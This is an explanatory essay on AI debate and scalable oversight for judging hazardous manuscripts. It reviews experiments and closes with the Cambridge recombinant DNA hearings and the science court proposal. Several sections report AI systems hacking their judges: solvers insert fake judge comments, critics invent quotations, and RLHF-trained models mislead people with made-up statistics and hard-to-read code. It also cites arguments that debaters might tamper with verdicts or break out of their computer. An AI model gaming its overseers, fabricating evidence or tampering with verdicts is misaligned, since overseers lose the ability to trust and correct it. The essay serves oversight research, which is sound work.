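Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each subject. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

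Panels of AI judges did badly when the judges were copies of one model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-copy panels, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results fit the theoretical worry about juries whose members share blind spots. Reviewers who want an AI jury to assess a hazard claim should at least draw its members from different companies.

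### What debate has to beat

In an earlier study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task tested. They reliably did better with debate than when answering alone only where the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy is also a doubtful measure. In a test on school mathematics, a 2024 model chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed whatever the model told it would score over 90% without supervising anything.

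They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

*p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for that one. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the AI argues, both probabilities are 100% and the difference is zero.

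Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 100 school mathematics problems with one judge model, and let some of the debaters use a calculator that the judge did not have. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge ignore the AI, apparently because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

The measure suits claims about danger better than accuracy does, because reviewers mainly want to know whether an AI could gain by lying about its manuscript. But they could calculate it only for manuscripts whose danger was already known, and success on those would not guarantee success on a more unusual one.

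### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate under harder conditions than most studies, because the judge could see the whole problem and proposed answer, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. One copy of the stronger model wrote and defended an answer, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, so neither had to argue for a position it judged false. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison, the same model defended its answer without a critic.

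The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with coloured grids. Computers could check every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right. They scored judges with macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by always saying "correct". For each of the two verdicts, they calculated

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of times the judge used that verdict rightly, *f* the number of times it used it wrongly, and *m* the number of times it should have used it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75% but its macro-F1 is only 43%.

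| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked claims: consultancy | Judge checked claims: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

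The last two columns cover correct verdicts. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and this is probably the safer figure to rely on.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so these results cannot show whether one condition alone would be enough. The pairs that gained were also the most capable.

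*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one success and one failure. In the success, a programming problem asked for a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program treated *s* as impossible only when it was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The critic pointed this out and gave the example of a tree with three points, where a total of 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum, tried the example and rejected the program, which it had accepted without a critic.

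In the failure, a critic correctly said that a program broke when *n* was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, including a special case for zero that the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the pairs that gained, removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Leaving them out would shorten a review, but the result may depend on the task. A bug in a program often has a short counterexample, while a dispute like the one over the cipher lemma needs several replies. The critic was also free to agree, so it had less reason to invent an objection that needed a reply.

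When critics were wrong, they mostly endorsed a wrong answer and seldom invented a flaw in a right one. For a hazard claim, the consequence of this error depends on which statement the first AI defends. If it defends "this manuscript is safe", a critic who agrees too readily lets a dangerous manuscript through, whereas if it defends "this manuscript is dangerous", the same habit produces a false alarm. Reviewers who fear missed hazards would therefore prefer the first AI to argue that the manuscript is dangerous, although the theory of prover-estimator debate favoured putting the burden of proof on the side arguing that it is safe. A critic assigned to oppose the statement can't agree too readily, but the judge then learns nothing from the fact that the critic objects.

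Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before relying on debate for a new kind of question, people measure whether the critic beats the judge and then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Reading transcripts would work for hazard claims, but measuring the critic requires a set of cases with known answers.

People have labeled many chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, and experimenters could score debates against those labels. The scores would show how well debate reproduces people's opinions of text they could read, but they would not measure uplift, which is how much an answer helps someone cause a catastrophe. An insult may be labeled harmful without giving any such help, while an annotator would see nothing objectionable in a proof that shows how to break a common cipher. A debate procedure could therefore match every label and still miss every hazard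 that comes from a superhuman answer.

Sub-claims with known answers are a better source, such as how much computation older attacks on ciphers require. Even then, reviewers should not treat a bad argument as proof that its conclusion is false. In pilot debates about olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found models that reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could refute every step of such an argument without showing that the answer was wrong. Similarly, the hazard side may argue badly and still be right about the danger.

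### How checking a few facts can mislead

A small test shows that giving judges a fact checker can backfire, even if judges do better when they check claims. An AI model wrote descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one side's economy. Two debaters who could read the description argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge could not see the description, but could ask the fact checker, another model, a limited number of times whether the text supported a particular statement.

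| Share of debates the dishonest side won | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as large as the debaters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Much smaller judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tried |

Each figure comes from 318 debates except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. For the larger judge, two questions raised the number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30. There were no errors in the 39 debates with 20 questions, but that sample is too small to show that 20 questions were better than none.

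Two mistakes caused most of the damage. Sometimes the honest debater made a statement that was true in substance but went slightly beyond the text. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the fact checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge then lost faith in the honest side. This kind of mistake caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

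In about 80% of its new errors, the smaller judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received confirmation of it, and concluded that the debater's whole case was sound.

A better fact checker would prevent many of the mistakes about wording. Irrelevant truths are harder to handle, and a superhuman manuscript would contain many of them. The safe side could truthfully say that the manuscript never mentions banks, and a check would confirm it. But an attack on a cipher works whether or not its author mentions banks. Before using up a question, the judge could ask both debaters what would follow from each possible reply. The civil servant in the cipher debate did something similar by asking for a formula that both sides accepted and that settled their dispute.

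### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In the experiments so far, nobody had trained the debaters for the particular judge. But debate was originally a training method, and training puts much more pressure on a judge. A model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. This encourages judge hacking, which researchers usually treat as a form of reward hacking.

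Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, the model also learned to play a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If the solver won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

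Under ordinary training, the solver learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

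(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. That is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players, but they admit that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

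They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the stronger one, which suggests that the finding about first messages holds only for judges that can do some checking themselves.

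Rewards also had more effect than instructions. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack nearly everything, because it earned nothing by agreeing. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly instead, since that was the easier way to win. The solvers' result is encouraging, though overcoming a bad instruction is a mild test compared with overcoming a model's learned deception.

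In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for telling the truth. It quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. A debater may therefore correctly identify a manuscript as dangerous and still be unable to convince a weaker judge.

The training used only the judge's verdicts, so a company could train debaters on hazard claims in the same way, but it could not check whether the training worked. Kenton and colleagues noticed the hacking, and could confirm that the length limit stopped it, because they could compare verdicts with correct answers. On hazard claims, a rising win rate for the safe side could mean better arguments or a fooled judge. Designers would have to set the limits using mathematics problems and hope that they also suited arguments about what hostile groups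 might do. They may not, because 150 words is enough to state a lemma but probably not enough to explain an unfamiliar risk fairly.

### Why critics exploited the judge elsewhere

In a similar but less successful experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, according to Kenton and colleagues. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

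Kenton and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the difficulty of the problems. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of theirs, and its solutions were easy to judge, so it had little to learn from training except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by cutting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. The two experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest, since critics in both hacked the judge when nothing restrained them.

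In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, published in October, Wang (2026) asked what determines how fast and how far a judge can be fooled. The experiment did not use debate. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics with eight judges, in 12 model-judge combinations. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 did the computing and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang says he checked the results.

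Judges accepted many more answers, though the answers stayed the same or got worse. One judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers were fluent and ordinary. The strongest judge accepted one in which the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

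Wang measured the damage as

*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀),

where *F*₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and *F* is the share it accepts later. If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60%, *h* is 0.4 / 0.8, or one half: training has exposed half of the protection it once gave.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). It is unclear what determines the pace of the hacking. If it were the judge's lead over the trained model, a bigger lead should delay the hacking, but in one planned comparison, the judge with the bigger lead reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the judge's own skill. The study also provides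 little evidence about judges far weaker than the debaters, because its judges answered only "yes" or "no" without reasoning, and just one was smaller than the model it judged.

Model size was a poor guide to judging skill across model families. Three judges of about the same size, from different developers, reached *h* values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Someone choosing an AI judge for hazard claims would want to test its skill on such claims, but there is no answer key to test it against.

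### Resolving the disagreement together

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed to stop rewarding persuasion, because it causes so much of the trouble. In their procedure, two different AI models answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, which is the premise or step they disagree on. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

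The test used 620 difficult questions, mostly from graduate-level science and other specialist subjects. In each discussion, one adviser started with the right answer.

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Joint resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone, no judge | 64.6% |

Joint resolution clearly beat debate, but following the better adviser would have done slightly better than joint resolution. Reviewers would need a track record to know which adviser was better. On the hardest set of questions, one pair of advisers talked each other out of right answers so often that the judge was right only about 38% of the time, compared with 57% when the advisers didn't interact.

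The judge contributed almost nothing. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues counted. When both advisers settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, neither was left to argue against it. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than joint resolution.

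Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. That assumption is hard to accept for a hazard claim, because one reason to hold a debate is that the AI that wrote the manuscript may want it released. Two systems with similar training might agree that the manuscript is safe because they share a blind spot or a goal, and a weak judge would almost certainly accept their conclusion.

The search for a crux may still be worth keeping. Two systems could first work out together which sub-claim they disagree about, such as whether the lemma on page 212 applies to keys of the size in use, and then argue about it from fixed sides. If they reported no disagreement, reviewers could assign one of them to attack the agreed answer before accepting it.

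## Experiments on AI persuading people of falsehoods

An AI that argues against an answer may win because the answer is wrong or because the AI argues well. Debate is safe only if being right helps a debater more than superior skill helps its opponent. As an illustration, suppose the chance that the honest side wins is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*t* + *s*)),

where *t* is the advantage of being right and *s* is the honest side's lead in skill, which is negative if the liar is more skilful. If *t* is 1 and the two are equally skilled, the honest side wins 73% of the time. If the liar leads by 2, it wins only 27% of the time. Using two copies of one model as debaters keeps *s* near zero, so the verdict then depends on *t*. If *t* is also zero, the debate is a coin toss, however brilliant the debaters are.

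### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade others. The four experiments involved 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

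The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some groups, a lot of preparation. Some laypeople had been selected from 1,154 entrants through a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

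| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

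Much of the AI's lead seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

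Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Reviewers could therefore ask a judge to confirm a verdict after a delay, before publishing anything. But by then the judge might have forgotten the good arguments along with the bad ones.

### Whether accuracy made a difference

Policy positions have no agreed correct answer, so these results do not show how often the AI persuaded people of something false. Hackenburg and colleagues did check the factual claims that persuaders made. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

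The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited its length and speed. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

People also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that it had lied or made things up was 0.05, where zero means no relationship. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

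If these associations reflect cause and effect, being right gives a persuader only a small advantage when nobody argues back. But the researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to tell the truth or to lie. A persuader can also use false claims to support a sensible policy, so the accuracy of the claims is a poor guide to whether people ended up with the right opinion.

### Answers trained to win approval

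In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers and found a more direct problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every practice answer is expensive, so developers usually train a second model to imitate human ratings.

The researchers trained small models to answer QuALITY reading questions and to write programs, without telling them to mislead anyone. For reading, they used two imitations of human ratings, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

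Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. The readers could consult the story but had only three minutes. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Mistaken verdicts, before training | Mistaken verdicts, after training |
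|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved a larger share of the answers after training, although the share that were correct barely changed. In the first row, the readers' final accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

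The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One supported its answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

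Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Since the training method was otherwise similar, this suggests that the choice of reward was the main cause of the difference. For claims about hazards, developers would have to reward approval instead.

A probe, a tool that looks for signs of bad answers in a model's internal activity, did not help either. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. This may be because the second model did not represent its answers as false. If so, cross-examination might also fail, as it did with obfuscated arguments.

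The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were short. Still, like reviewers of a long manuscript, the readers had all the text but could not make full use of it.

### The same adviser arguing for truth and for falsehood

A better way to estimate the advantage of being right is to have one AI argue for true answers in some conversations and false answers in others, on the same set of questions. Rahman and colleagues did this in 2025, in consultancy sessions about COVID-19 claims. More judges started right than wrong, so the consultant had more chances to mislead judges than to correct them. The small change in judges' overall accuracy, from 61.4% to 60.0%, therefore doesn't show that truth and falsehood were equally persuasive.

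A rough calculation corrects for this. Of every 1,000 judges, 614 started with the right answer, and the consultant would have argued against about half of them, or 307. Of those judges, 49% kept the right answer, so about 157 lost it. Since 600 ended up right, about 143 must have switched from wrong to right. The consultant would have argued for the truth to about half of the 386 who started wrong, or 193. It therefore corrected about 74% of the judges it tried to correct, but misled only 51% of those it tried to mislead.

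The calculation assumes that the consultant argued each side equally often to both groups and that judges changed their answers only when the consultant disagreed with them. It suggests that the consultant was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, even without an opponent. But the judges had lived through the pandemic and may have partly remembered the right answers, which reviewers of a superhuman answer could not do.

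### What an opponent might change

The AIs tested by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues argued without an opponent. If one AI can move a person 13 points towards a policy, a second might move them 13 points back. The two effects could cancel and leave the person to judge the evidence, or just confuse them. One-sided experiments can't show which would happen, because they measure how far an argument moves someone before anybody has answered it.

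An opponent should do best against false claims that are easy to expose. If a model makes up a quotation from the story, its opponent can point out that the story does not contain it. A subtle mistake about cause and effect takes longer to explain, and a judge with three minutes may not follow the explanation.

The number of claims is a harder problem because refuting a claim often takes more words than making it. Even with equal word limits, the hazard side might have room to answer only 12 of the safe side's 37 claims. The judge may then count the other 25 in favour of release, even if some are false or irrelevant. A rule that makes the verdict depend on one disputed sub-claim would help, provided the case really depends on that sub-claim.

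Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments also had a different task from a judge's. They reported their own opinions and had no reason to test each claim. A judge who expects one side to lie might be more suspicious, but that suspicion could also make the judge reject true claims.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Irving

Researchers disagree about whether facing an opponent is enough to keep a persuasive AI honest. Yudkowsky and Irving discussed scalable oversight for much of a 90-minute public debate in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they first took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation,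 signalled strong disagreement.

One objection to relying on an opposing debater is judge hacking, since training favours whatever persuades the judge, true or not. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took this further in a comment on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a written discussion between the researcher Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky. Byrnes argued that an AI that plans how to win would probably think of breaking out of its computer and hacking the judge or the other debater. He doubted that an AI that did not plan in this way could do anything important enough to change the world's prospects. He thought Yudkowsky's objection was similar.

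Byrnes later called this a false dichotomy, because an AI might try to win while respecting the spirit of the rules. He still thought straightforward debate training would more likely than not produce an AI with destructive aims. He reasoned that the training would make the AI value something about winning but give it no particular reason to dislike taking over the world, which might get it more of what it valued.

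Shah replied that people are very capable without pursuing their goals by every possible means, and that an AI might similarly become better at choosing among ordinary arguments without considering a wider range of plans. Another participant objected that Shah hoped such systems would do things no person can, such as outperform every human alignment researcher, and that this would require a more powerful search for plans. Shah put the chance of disaster in his own scenario at perhaps 30%, but said that this estimate was very unstable and that 50% was also plausible.

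Irving's side starts from the 2018 paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Training may make a debater a better liar, but it also makes the opponent better at exposing lies. The liar has to defend its whole case, while an equally able opponent needs to find only one serious flaw. So *t* in the formula should stay above zero as both debaters improve, and it may grow. Obfuscated arguments are the main known exception, so Irving and his co-authors have worked on protocols to deal with them.

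This answers the worry about misleading arguments better than it answers Byrnes's worry about hacking. An opponent can rebut a false statement about a lemma, but a rebuttal can't help if the computer has been hacked to record the wrong verdict. Other safeguards would have to prevent the hack. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine some form of scalable oversight, a lot of monitoring, and character training, which shapes how a model is disposed to behave.

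### A test that could separate the two positions

Researchers could test which of the two positions on persuasion is right by making both debaters more skilful, keeping them equally matched, and measuring how often the honest side wins. The questions would need known answers that the judge cannot look up, and they should not rely on a story that only the debaters can see and quote. The physics puzzles that Barnes and Christiano used would be suitable. Researchers would train each generation of debaters with the same kind of judge who hears the final debates.

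Suppose the honest side won 70% of debates in the first generation and 82% in the third. In the formula, *t* would have risen from about 0.8 to 1.5, as Irving's side would hope. If the honest side's share instead fell from 70% to 55%, *t* would have dropped to 0.2, and Yudkowsky's side would have good evidence that skill was outweighing truth. Results so far are mixed. Judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics learned to fool their AI judge when nothing restrained them.

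Testing Byrnes's worry would take a different experiment. Researchers could put debaters in a sealed computer system, leave them a way to tamper with the recorded verdict, and count how often they do so as training continues. Frequent tampering would support his worry. If the debaters never tampered, the result would be harder to interpret, because a capable AI might have behaved well after recognising the test.

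## How people have argued over dangerous research

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, people who could not assess a danger themselves had to judge it by listening to experts who disagreed. The best-known cases are few and are not a random sample. They became famous because somebody raised an alarm, so they would not include a hazard that everyone overlooked.

### A jury of Cambridge residents

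In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which puts DNA from one organism into another. The laboratory would have P3 containment, the third of four levels of physical protection. Harvard's biologists disagreed about the plan. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one professor who said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory, and another who asked whether visitors might become infected. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee tried to deflect questions about the city's residents by saying that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world".

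This did not reassure the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who called public hearings. The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that national guidelines classed as more dangerous, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan (1976) explained in a letter to the council how he chose the board's members. Some people had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two camps would try to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and most who understood the subject already had an opinion on it. He instead appointed nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. Two were doctors, but none did scientific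 research.

The opposing scientists still took part, but as witnesses. Cambridge Day reports that the board ran itself like a jury and heard both sides, and *A Controversy On Tape* adds that its members cross-examined the experts. This resembles an AI debate, in which the debaters argue but have no vote. However, the board could also hire its own consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, whereas a judge who hears only two debaters depends on what they choose to mention.

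The board also had far more time than the judges in debate experiments. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims spent about 11 minutes on each debate. A single panel working full-time would need about 36 years to spend 100 hours on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

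Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, rather than whether genetic engineering was dangerous in general. He also listed narrower matters to examine, such as containment methods, checks that laboratories followed the rules, and plans for accidents such as a fire. Scheffler notes that the board declared the "philosophical issues" outside its task. Even with this narrower scope, scientists could offer little more than conjecture about how likely a new organism was to cause disease.

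In January 1977, the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, thought the most important condition was probably that P3 experiments use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board did not put its reasoning in symbols, but the risk is roughly

P(escape) × P(survival after escape) × P(harm after survival).

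The experts could not agree on the last probability, the chance of harm. But if weakened bacteria reduce the middle probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the overall risk falls a thousandfold whatever the last probability is. The board could therefore reach a verdict without deciding which experts were right.

Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said the condition added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the precautions would have been enough for the most dangerous class of experiments. The biologist George Wald, who opposed it, praised the board for its "sober judgement". Because Wald's side lost, his praise is good evidence that people accepted the procedure, but they could have accepted it even if it gave the wrong answer.

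It is also unclear what persuaded the board. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research argued more skilfully and had the existing data on their side. In the formula used earlier for persuasion, they had the advantage in both truth, *t*, and skill, *s*, so we cannot tell from the verdict how much each contributed. A case in which the less skilled speakers had the better evidence would have been a harder test. The witnesses also seem to have been mostly sincere. They interpreted limited evidence differently, and nobody had assigned them a side. Lay people who can weigh the views of sincere experts might still do badly against an AI debater that will say whatever wins.

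The council turned most of the recommendations into law in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the national guidelines strictly, and the city banned P4 research. The virologist David Baltimore complained that the rules forbade work he could legally have done elsewhere, and the city's health commissioner conceded that many biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues outside Cambridge.

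Enforcement was weaker than the rules suggest. The city accidentally repealed them in 1978, and the mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about setting up a laboratory. In 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, though the company said the organism was not dangerous. When research is judged safe under certain conditions, somebody has to check years later that those conditions still hold.

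Experts later reached a consensus that recombinant DNA was safe, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that actors re-enacted the first hearing that year in the room where it had taken place. The absence of a disaster is consistent with the board's verdict, but it doesn't show whether the extra precautions were necessary.

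### A court for facts alone

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a standing institution for disputes of this kind. A presidential advisory group recommended the idea, by then called a "science court", in 1976, the year of the Cambridge hearings. Experts on each side of a technical dispute would argue before a panel of judges. The judges would rule on the facts but, according to *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977), would make no decisions or recommendations about what to do.

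Kantrowitz, in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, traced the idea back to the Renaissance, when science won enough independence to state facts that the authorities disliked. In the invented debate about the cipher, his rule would let the judge decide how many steps the attack takes, but leave someone else to decide whether the benefits of publishing the manuscript justify the risk. That seems sensible, since being good at following a technical argument gives a judge no special authority over how much risk other people should bear.

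The rule is difficult to apply when one side has to show that something does not happen. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, gives the example of an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 people who drink that much, and none falls ill. If the juice harmed one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

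(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%.

The study is therefore good evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000, but it could easily miss a risk of 1 in 100,000. Ruling out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million people. The judges have to decide how much evidence is enough to call the juice safe, and because that depends on how bad a mistake would be, their ruling on the facts includes a judgment about values.

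No government set up the court, and its supporters never ran a full-scale test. The name was part of the trouble, because it suggested an official body with the power to dictate scientific truth, the opposite of what its supporters intended. Critics also doubted that anyone could separate facts from values in disputes over things like toxic chemicals. The proposal became too controversial to survive. As a result, one of the closest historical precedents for AI debate produced no verdicts to compare with later events.

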